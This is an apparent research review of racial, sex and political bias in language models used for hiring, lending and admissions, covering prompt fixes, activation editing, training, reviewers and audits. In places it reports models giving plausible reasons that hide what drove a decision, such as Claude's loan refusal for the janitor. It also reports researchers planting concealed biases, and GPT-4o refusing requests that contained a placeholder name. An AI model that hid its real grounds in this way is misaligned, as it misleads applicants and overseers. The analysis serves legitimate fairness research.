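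The instruction, in Japanese, was to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for anything from a reduction of about 40% to an increase of about 13%, so the data are less definite than the researchers' conclusion that the instruction failed in all five models.

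The models may also have responded differently. With the instruction added, the standardised gap fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o, a fifth in Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly half in DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3.3 70B it rose from a non-significant 0.07 to a significant 0.13. The margins of error before and after overlap in all four models, so none of these changes is certain. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, and another might have worked better.

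They also tried a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder. This necessarily removed the gap, because the man's and the woman's applications were then identical. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of a safety filter. An employer who had tested the name filter only with another model would not have discovered this problem before using it with GPT-4o.

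Some instructions may push a model further in the direction it already leans. Gerszberg and colleagues told their models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly. Neither this statement nor asking the models for reasons reduced bias consistently. With one of the two interventions, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. With the diversity statement in the prompt, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, the largest pay gap in the study. These are the most extreme of many results, so they show only what can happen. The researchers also judged success by the statistical significance of a gap rather than its size, which makes their comparison of the two interventions hard to interpret.

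### Testing an instruction before relying on it

An employer, bank or agency that wants to use an instruction has to test it with the same model and version, language, form of answer and full prompt that it will use in practice. The prompt should include even the parts that seem unrelated to race, such as a paragraph about company culture. The organization should run the same applications with and without the instruction. Otherwise it will not know whether the instruction helped, and in a case like Llama's it might do better to leave it out.

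The test needs many borderline applications. Suppose a model gives different answers to the two applications in one pair out of ten. With 240 pairs, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 percentage points either way, so a real gap of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,800 pairs. Models make their decisions in seconds, so a test of this size is practical, which it never was for researchers who posted résumés to employers.

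A test of an instruction should measure more than the gap between groups, because the instruction may also change the share of applicants who succeed, the number of refusals, and whether the model still prefers better-qualified applicants. The share who succeeded changed when Gerszberg and colleagues asked for reasons. The test should also cover every attribute the organisation cares about, because an instruction that works for one may do nothing for another. For example, the equal-opportunity statement that Veldanda and colleagues tried reduced Claude v1's bias against pregnant applicants but not its gap between applicants of different political parties. All four instructions that Karvonen and Marks used mention political views, but the researchers varied only race and sex, so their results do not show whether mentioning political views reduces political bias.

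A good test result may not hold when the setting changes. A company might test its prompt in a year when it is hiring freely, then add a line the next year telling the model to pass only the top tenth of applicants. It would have no obvious reason to repeat its test for racial bias, but a line like that brought back gaps of 7 and 8 points in two of the three commercial models.

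## Can training or editing the model remove the bias?

Because instructions proved unreliable with realistic prompts, researchers have tried changing the model itself, either by editing its activations or by training it further. In hiring tests, editing the activations has removed most of the gaps that instructions left.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

An activation is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If applications with White names tend to lie on one side of this space and applications with Black names on the other, the line between the two averages gives a direction that encodes race. Affine concept editing moves every application to the same position along that direction, halfway between the groups. Karvonen and Marks carried it out at each layer as follows:

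1. They ran the model on texts about people from each group and averaged the activations, which gave two averages, **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers which always vary widely would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. This is the direction **u**.
3. They computed each average's position along **u**, written ⟨**r**, **u**⟩, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The midpoint of the two positions is the target *b*.
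4. While the model read an application, they replaced every activation **v** with **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**.

They made this replacement at every token (a word or piece of a word), for race and sex together.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary equally, so dividing by the standard deviation changes nothing. The average activation is (5, 4) for White names and (2, 0) for Black names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 6.2 and 1.2 along **u**, and *b* is 3.7. The table shows one application under two names.

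| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (6, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Position along **u** | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift needed to reach 3.7 | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Activation after the edit | (4.62, 1.16) | (4.62, 1.16) |

The two versions are now identical, so the rest of the model cannot treat them differently. Real pairs do not differ exactly along **u**, so some trace of the name remains.

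The edit can also remove information that the employer wants. If more experience moves an activation at right angles to **u**, the edit does not change that difference. But suppose experience moves it by (2, 0), which is partly along **u**. The edit then changes the difference to (1.28, −0.96), which is a fifth shorter.

A simpler method sets the position along **u** to zero for both versions, which in the example is outside the range where either group normally lies. Karvonen and Marks found that this worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, which is why they chose the midpoint.

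### What the edit did to hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks found their directions in Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision scenarios, then applied them to real résumés to test whether an edit built from one kind of text would work on another. In four open models, the edit reduced gaps by race and sex to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. Before the edit, Mistral's racial gap with Meta's company text was more than 11 points.

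The edit also reduced the gap of about 8 points that two of the models had shown when only a college suggested race. The texts used to find the race direction signalled race through names, so the smaller gap is evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

The researchers checked whether the edits had damaged the models by running them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recording how many candidates each model advanced.

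| Model | MMLU score | Change | Advanced, simple prompt | Advanced, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% to 79.82% | −0.10 | 87% to 86% | 40% to 33% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% to 75.19% | −0.48 | 95% to 95% | 80% to 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% to 76.18% | −1.11 | 93% to 95% | 83% to 87% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% to 69.48% | −3.71 | 86% to 85% | 54% to 67% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where lowering Black candidates to the White candidates' rate would reduce the average by about 6 points. But it accounts for at most about 10 points of Gemma 3 12B's 13.5-point rise. This model's racial gap was about 10 points, so raising White candidates to the Black candidates' rate would add only about 5, and closing a gap of similar size between men and women could add another 5. The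 edit must also have made the model more lenient in some other way.

Neither check shows whether the edited models still preferred stronger candidates. An employer would need to test that, for example with résumés a recruiter had sorted by quality.

The method also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet cannot apply the edit, although the model's developer could. The tests covered only two attributes, with two groups for each.

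### An edit that did not transfer

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested a related method on two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit applicants to a university or hire them for a job, and each applicant's name suggested that they were White, Black, Asian or Latino. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino applicants for jobs. Telling the models not to discriminate often made one or the other accept or reject nearly everybody.

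Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of the activation that carried race, rather than subtracting averages. To test a part, they copied it from one applicant's activation into another's. If the part carried race, the model's answer should change as it would if the names had been swapped. The best part they found in Gemma had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and passed this test about 85% of the time. They then replaced that part with its average over all races.

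Their bias score measures how much a model's answers vary when the same qualifications are presented with each of four races. It is 0 when all four answers agree and 50 when they split two against two, and the researchers average it over all profiles. For university admissions, the edit cut Gemma's score by 57%, from 13.5 to 5.8. Judging by these scores, the answer depended on race in about three in ten profiles before the edit and about one in eight afterwards. For hiring, Gemma's score fell by 38%. Llama's score fell by 32% for admissions, but the edit failed for hiring.

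Gemma's original preference also seems to have reversed slightly. It admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 58% and 63% afterwards. The published rates are all multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests about 400 applicants of each race, so the 5-point gap after the edit could be due to chance.

The edit that Nguyen and Tan built for admissions also worked on Gemma's hiring decisions. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from about 41% to about 4%. The bias score also fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, which an operator who looked only at that score would have counted as a success. It fell because a model that rejects nearly everyone can't treat groups very differently.

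The later edit may have kept working when the text changed, while this one did not, because Karvonen and Marks used larger models, one direction per attribute instead of 500 dimensions, or every layer instead of one. No experiment has tested which of these differences mattered. The two sets of results also measure different things. Karvonen and Marks report a net gap, in which a decision changed in favour of a Black candidate cancels one changed in favour of a White candidate, while the bias score counts both. A model with a net gap of less than 1 point could still give many applicants a different answer because of their names.

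### Training on matched pairs

A developer could instead train the model to treat matched applications alike, so users would not need to edit anything while it runs. Some newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues have no measurable racial gap in interview rates, so training can evidently produce equal treatment on at least one task. But Wang and colleagues found that ordinary post-training can also produce bias in hiring.

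*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports a similar problem with written answers. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. In this training, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers to a prompt about a woman are compared only with each other, so nothing in the training pushes them to be as good as answers to the same prompt about a man.

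Comparing the two sets of scores would not fix this, because a reward model is trained to rank answers to the same prompt, and its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The reward model Demir and colleagues used gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a man or a White person.

The researchers solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose answers about the man average 8 and answers about the woman average 6. The researchers change the words for sex in the woman's answers and score them again under the man's prompt, where they average 7.5. Only half a point of the gap comes from the answers, and the rest comes from the prompt's effect on the reward model's scores. The training penalises the half point, then repeats the comparison under the woman's prompt.

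The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They trained the model to answer consistently only on pairs where the difference should not matter. Affine concept editing does not make this distinction. In a model used in an emergency department, it would weaken the signal of a patient's sex even when abdominal pain could come from a pregnancy.

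Demir and colleagues report that their training reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and that the model still adapted its answers where race or gender mattered. But they mainly targeted open-ended writing, and a bank cannot infer from a smaller gap in the quality of advice how many loan approvals would change. They also tried a simpler objective that may suit yes-or-no decisions better, which penalises any difference between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. They consider it too strict for long answers, where pronouns should differ, but that objection does not apply to one-word decisions.

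Developers can also intervene earlier. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model so that unequal scoring does not pass into the model it trains. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) uses a fine-tuned model to rewrite job advertisements in less biased language, rather than altering how the hiring decision is made. It then checks how diverse the best-matching candidates are, which tests group fairness but not individual fairness.

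### Stereotype quizzes and side effects

Many debiasing methods have been tested only on quizzes. In BBQ, a widely used one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about short scenes, some of which give too little information to determine the answer. A biased model answers these with a stereotype. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) reports that its method cut bias scores on BBQ by 80% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, much more than Nguyen and Tan achieved on admissions. This is weak evidence that the method would work for loans or jobs. The right answer to many BBQ questions is "not enough information", but a lender has to approve or refuse, and a model can learn to give that answer without changing how it makes lending decisions.

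Quizzes have been more useful for showing side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models, including editing activations and adding instructions to the prompt, and measured stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing one kind of bias often worsened another, and in most runs the model also became worse at ordinary language tasks, though larger models were less affected.

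The same thing happens in older systems that make predictions from tables of data. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. These percentages show how often fairness fell, not by how much, and may not carry over to language models.

They are still a reason to check attributes other than the one being corrected. Karvonen and Marks edited how the model handles race and sex, and measured bias only on those two attributes. Post-trained models also tend to penalise disabled and older applicants, and the edit could have reduced those penalties, increased them or left them unchanged.

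### Can the bias come back?

A model may make equal decisions across racial groups because it has no information about race when it decides, or because it has learned not to use that information. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers, suggests that the usual training teaches a model not to use the information but doesn't remove it. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that were identical except for a Black or White name. It approved 27.1% of the Black applicants and 27.3% of the White ones. Yet the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer and nearly vanished only at the last layer.

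The researchers then retrained the model to refuse Black applicants while treating White applicants as before. They adjusted 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, all in one layer, using 500 pairs of applications and less than a dollar of computing. Approvals for Black applicants fell sharply on new applications with names the model had not seen in training.

This experiment shows how easily someone could add discrimination on purpose, but not that bias would return by itself. Tripathy and Buckmann did not try the same retraining on a model whose race signal had been edited out, so it is unclear whether editing would offer more protection. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose accidentally removed a model's safeguards. A bank that trains a fair model further on its own loan files should therefore test it for bias again.

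They also pushed the activations of approved White applicants towards the Black average. At middle layers, a strong enough push turned almost all 32 approvals into refusals, while the reverse push rarely turned a Black applicant's refusal into an approval. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than a name would cause. The model already refused most applications, so some of the new refusals may be its default response when disrupted. Pushes based on differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but those differences were also smaller, so this check does not fully rule out disruption.

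### Training against political bias

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. They had found that models often criticise one side freely but hedge or refuse when asked to criticise the other. A model could treat both sides alike by hedging about everything, or be equally helpful to both by writing slanted prose for each. To prevent both, the researchers rewarded balanced framing and useful answers in the same training run, with about 500 prompts for each goal.

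| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing of opposing subjects | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness across opposing subjects | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, a test by Anthropic researchers | 82% | 98% |

Instructing a model had less effect than training it. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text that Anthropic uses to ask for even-handedness, consistent framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Other language models scored the first two tests, and the trained Qwen model's framing score ranged from 45% to 62% depending on the judge, though it always stayed well above the untrained model's.

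The test closest to allocation was one from *Utility Engineering* that measures how much a model values the lives of different groups. Before training, the implied value of a life in groups such as progressives, conservatives and libertarians differed from that of a political moderate's life by an average factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5. For race, measured against White people, it fell from about 38 to about 3. The training was about political subjects, so the smaller racial gap is an encouraging side effect. But the model still valued some lives several times as much as others, and the test did not involve applications for loans, jobs, benefits or care.

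None of these tests shows whether a Republican and a Democrat with the same résumé would get the same decision. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, to make a model write neutral summaries even when the request is politically slanted. That could matter to a caseworker who relies on summaries, but the researchers scored only the summaries, not decisions based on them.

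Researchers could measure the effect on allocation by repeating Veldanda and colleagues' political party experiment on Qwen3-14B before and after the training. Testing both versions would require only a few hundred résumés.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Every method described here requires someone to name the attribute first. Affine concept editing takes averages over texts from two known groups. For matched-pair training, someone has to choose which words to swap, and *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* requires people's group membership to be labelled or inferred.

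The arithmetic of the edit shows what happens to everything else. Let **w** be a direction that encodes political activism, and **v**′ the activation after an edit for race. Its position along **w** is

⟨**v**′, **w**⟩ = ⟨**v**, **w**⟩ − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)⟨**u**, **w**⟩

If the two directions are at right angles, ⟨**u**, **w**⟩ is zero and the edit leaves the activism signal unchanged. If they overlap, the edit changes that signal as a side effect, which may help or hurt activists. Claude v1's decisions strongly favored Democrats but showed no significant gap by race or sex, so even a perfect edit for those two attributes could have left the party gap in place.

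An operator who thought of party membership could build a direction for it from pairs of résumés. But the model might still treat the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans as political. If it marks down anyone who mentions politics, moving both parties to the midpoint would make them equal but leave both behind applicants who don't mention politics. The operator would also need other directions to correct for bias against tenants' organisers or animal-rights campaigners. Few employers would have thought to include one for scepticism of AI, though models turned down applicants sceptical of AI in the experiment by Mao and colleagues.

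Researchers have looked for ways to find such attributes without naming them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features that people can inspect. When Tripathy and Buckmann applied one to Gemma 3, none of the features that differed between Black and White applicants had a recognisable connection to race, although the two groups' activations clearly differed. Karvonen and Marks found that models whose decisions relied on more features related to race or gender seemed to show more bias later, in realistic settings, but they had too few models to be confident and could not reliably predict which instructions would fail. An employer cannot count on the tool to find a bias that nobody suspected, because it can miss race even when researchers are looking for it.

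## Would reviewers or audits notice the bias?

An employer or bank that cannot remove a model's bias can still try to catch it by reading the reasons the model gives, having a person check each decision, or auditing the results. Researchers have tested how well the first two methods work, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023.

### The model's written reasons

Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision with the name and pronouns but never acknowledged race or sex in its reasoning. They knew which attributes to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the search, so that nobody has to name the attribute in advance. The method has five steps:

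1. The researchers sort a set of applications into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each group to a language model, which proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. It sees the applications but not the decisions.
2. For each attribute, another model writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
3. A third model checks up to 100 of these pairs for other differences. The researchers drop the attribute unless at least 75% of the pairs are clean.
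4. The model under test writes out its reasoning and decides on both versions. The researchers apply McNemar's test to the decisions, with a Bonferroni correction that usually brings the significance threshold to about 0.001.
5. The researchers discard any attribute that the model often gives as a reason. The limit is 30% of its answers, both on the original applications and on the pairs where its decision changed.

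The remaining bias is unverbalised. The researchers used the method to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

They report 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Many of these are the same bias tested in several ways, such as by changing a first name, a pronoun or a job title ("male Director"). Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The method also detected effects that earlier audits had not tested for, such as the effect of a loan application's tone. The table gives examples.

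| Attribute | Decision | Model | Change in acceptance, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | University place | QwQ-32B | +6.0 | 2.3 to 9.8 |
| Minority ethnicity | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| Male | Interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | −5.1 | −7.3 to −2.8 |
| Good English | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 |
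| Fluent Spanish | Interview | QwQ-32B | +4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| Female | Loan | GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | −0.9 to 4.2 |

One of the loan applications came from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have no reason to object. Claude cited ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of its answers across all the pairs in which ethnicity changed its decision.

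#### How many of these findings might be false?

A third of the published intervals include zero, as in the last row of the table, but the intervals are too wide. The researchers calculated them as if the two versions of each application came from unrelated people. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, and all the reported effects are statistically significant under it.

The bigger risk is that the two versions differ in more than the attribute. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason. For example, longer résumés also contained more achievements. Some flawed pairs probably still got through, because the checking model is imperfect. When a person rated 75 of the pairs on a five-point scale, their rating was within one point of the model's 80% of the time.

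Another test suggests that adding almost anything to a résumé may help slightly. The researchers had new versions written three times for each of nine attributes and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. Acceptance was higher with the attribute than without it every time. The average rise was 1.6 points for the four attributes that the method had flagged as biases, such as being Black or female, and 2.0 points for the five it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate. Some of those five are real qualifications, so they are not a clean control, but the comparison shows that a rise of this size is not limited to the attributes flagged as biases.

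This cannot explain the results on sex, because women did better whether the method added "female" or "male". The same is true of race in loans and admissions. In hiring, the method found racial effects only when it added the Black identity, so some doubt remains. It also tested Spanish only by adding it. In a small follow-up, however, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in four models, while French and German had little effect. None of those differences remained statistically significant after correction, but they suggest that the models may have responded to ethnicity and not just to an extra line about languages.

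A bias can also be real without being unfair. A lender has little excuse for preferring formal prose, but an employer may reasonably want someone who speaks Spanish. The researchers leave whoever uses the method to judge which biases are unfair.

#### What the method misses

When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a bias by sex every time but a bias by ethnicity only twice, so finding no bias in a single run is weak evidence that a model is fair. With 1,600 pairs, one in five of which received different decisions, a bias would have to be about 4.6 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

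They also planted 40 secret biases in a model by instructing it to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The method found 34 of them. These biases were meant to decide every case, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would find a natural bias of 3 points.

The hiring test did not cover age. Every pair of applications written to test it failed the quality check, because the versions meant to make an applicant look older also gave that person a longer career. Other experiments have found that post-trained models tend to choose older applicants less often, so an employer who relied on this method alone could miss that bias.

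#### When the reasons do reveal something

A model's written reasons are more useful for detecting large effects than small ones. Living in the same city as the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and the model discussed location every time location changed the decision. In hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. In loan decisions, good English had a much smaller effect, and models rarely mentioned it. A reviewer used to the hiring system's explanations would wrongly expect the lending system's explanations to include the effect too.

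Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually open about race. In university admissions, it often guessed applicants' race from their names and sometimes counted it in their favour because they would add diversity. The method reported no biases for Grok on that task because it reports only hidden ones. It would also report none for a model that openly used race in every decision.

In the one direct comparison, training a model to reason at length did not reduce the number of hidden biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same pre-trained model, but only QwQ-32B was trained to reason at length. Each had three hidden biases in loan decisions, though not the same three.

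### Human reviewers

Most employers keep a person involved. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They then recruited 528 people in the United States online and tested whether these reviewers would correct a biased recommendation.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. An earlier group had judged these four candidates' work histories to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore chose either both White men and one of the two men of color, or one White man and both men of color.

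Each participant first chose without help, then saw recommendations in three more rounds. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as coming from AI. Some were neutral, some always favoured one group, and some had a moderate bias. The researchers took the size of the moderate bias from real embedding models that ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured the White men and how often participants did.

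| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always pro-White | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

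People's choices matched a moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the recommendations always favoured one group, people resisted a little but still followed them in 85% to 91% of cases.

The experiment's design probably encouraged participants to follow the AI's recommendation. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using it to break the tie. The experiment does not show that they would have accepted a weaker candidate on the AI's recommendation. Probably few of them were professional recruiters, and they had about a minute for each qualified résumé. Still, a model's bias is most likely to change the outcome in close decisions, where a reviewer also has the least reason to overrule the model.

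#### Did anything help?

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as a racial group and high status, and some employers use it in bias training. Those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect depended on the type of job, and Wilson and colleagues do not show that taking the test made people better at resisting the AI's advice specifically.

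Distrust of the AI gave only partial protection. Participants who considered its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when the AI always followed racial stereotypes, favouring White men for high-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones. When the AI did the opposite, their choices moved by 49 points. They may have recognised only the more familiar bias. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers watching for traditional prejudice may not notice when current chat models favour women and Black applicants, as they often do.

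Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment on German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. But bias is hard to notice from a single shortlist. A reviewer who sees two White men at the top cannot tell whether the model prefers White men or whether those two were the best candidates. A preference becomes visible only across many shortlists, which might go to different reviewers.

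#### Reviewers with biases of their own

In the American experiment, people who chose without AI showed no significant racial preference. A larger study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

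The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that human reviewers largely ignored the AI's advice and decided in line with their own prejudices, such as a belief that people of some nationalities are more reliable. Human review can therefore fail because people accept a biased recommendation or because they reject a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI still reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it.

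The two studies differ on how closely people follow AI advice, possibly because of differences in the participants, the tasks or how easily participants could tell the candidates apart. Neither study gives employers reason to assume that having a person approve the final decision removes the model's bias.

### What a required audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit of automated tools they use in hiring or promotion. The main figure is the impact ratio, a form of the adverse impact ratio that divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so an audit could in principle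 reveal a penalty that affects Black men but not Black women. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from White people and 500 from Black people, and the Black applicants are stronger on average. The table shows invented results.

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applications** | 240 of 400 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
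| **Weak applications** | 120 of 600 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| **All applications** | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Both selection rates are 36%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, a perfect result. Yet the tool advances Black applicants less often than White applicants of the same quality. If it treated them as it treats White applicants, it would advance 220 of them, or 44%. The impact ratio for White applicants would then be 36/44, or 0.82, so in this case removing the discrimination would make the tool look worse in the audit.

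A correspondence experiment would find the problem, because it compares each application with a copy of itself. It also detects much smaller effects. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, favouring Black candidates in about 720 more pairs than it favoured White ones. But it selected about 43.5% of Black candidates and 40.5% of White ones, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio was 0.98. Of all the gaps by race and sex in that study, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women would have produced a ratio below 0.8, at about 0.79.

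The impact ratio can reveal problems that a correspondence experiment misses, such as the effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement, so an employer needs both tests.

Even the limited audit may not happen. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that few companies were following the New York law. They also say that independent audits of hiring software are exceedingly rare and that companies' own statements about its fairness are often vague. They add that systems in which a person makes the final choice tend to receive less scrutiny than fully automated ones, although people in their experiment mostly passed the bias on.

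BBQ and tests of political even-handedness do not have a model make decisions about applicants, so the scores that developers publish from them are of limited use to an employer checking for bias. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wrote test scenarios for 70 kinds of decision, which come closer to what an employer needs.

#### The case against Workday

Lawsuits may uncover evidence that audits do not. According to Gao and colleagues, the case against the software company Workday is the first to target algorithmic hiring decisions broadly. The June 2026 ruling requires Workday to answer the plaintiffs' allegations but does not establish that its software discriminated against anyone.

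The evidence needed depends on the legal claim. Unequal selection rates among real applicants could support a claim of disparate impact. The most direct evidence that race, sex or age itself changed the results would be a test that runs the same applications through the software again with only that attribute altered. Published experiments on chat models cannot replace this test, because a commercial screening product may use a different model or rank applicants differently.

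### What the applicant sees

The janitor whose loan Claude refused would have learned, at most, that his stated income looked implausible. He might have accepted that sensible reason or sent in his payslips. He could not have known that the model had approved the same application with a different ethnicity, and he could not have found out by applying again as someone else without lying to the bank.

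Comparing his application with other people's would not help much either, since they would have different incomes, debts and credit scores. If a bank used Claude in this way and the effect was 6 percentage points, about 60 more of every 1,000 applicants like him would be refused than if they had belonged to a minority. None of the refused applicants could tell whether they were among those 60 or would have been refused anyway.

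The bank, by contrast, has the file, the prompt and access to the model, so it could change one word in the janitor's application and get a second decision within seconds.

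## Should a model be held to a stricter standard than the people it replaces?

An employer that stops using a biased model usually goes back to relying on people, who also discriminate. A fair comparison has to consider more than the size of the bias, because the same bias may do more harm when many employers use the same model.

### How biased are human employers?

Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about 3.2 percentage points between applicants with White and Black names. The largest later experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), found a smaller gap. The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues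 cite a lower figure from this experiment, 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

The racial gap among American employers was about 0.12 in log-odds, a measure that accounts for differences in overall success rates. Based on the rates Gao and colleagues published, the gap was 0.07 or less for twelve of their fourteen models, about 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of these models therefore responded to race less than the employers did, and usually in the opposite direction.

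However, when the prompt included Meta's company text, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of about 0.5 in Mistral and 0.3 to 0.4 in three commercial models, roughly two to four times the employers' gap.

Models also compare less favourably with employers on sex and age. Kline and colleagues found no average difference in how often employers contacted men and women, and could rule out one larger than about 0.6 points, while most chat models favour women. Employers contacted applicants over 40 less often than younger ones by 0.6 points, but the post-trained models in *Monocultural Biases* chose older applicants less often by 1.2 to 12.7 points. That test made the models choose between two people and left out ages 35 to 45, and both probably widened the gap.

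There is hardly any evidence of how politically biased human decision-makers are to compare models against. Listing a political club on a job application had no significant effect on employers, but the main estimate combines clubs of different leanings, so a penalty for one side and a bonus for the other could cancel out.

A better argument for models is that they are easier to test and correct. Kline and colleagues needed a national experiment to identify 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. An employer can test a model far more quickly and repeat the test after every change, but this is an advantage over human recruiters only if somebody tests the model and acts on the results.

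### The same rejection everywhere

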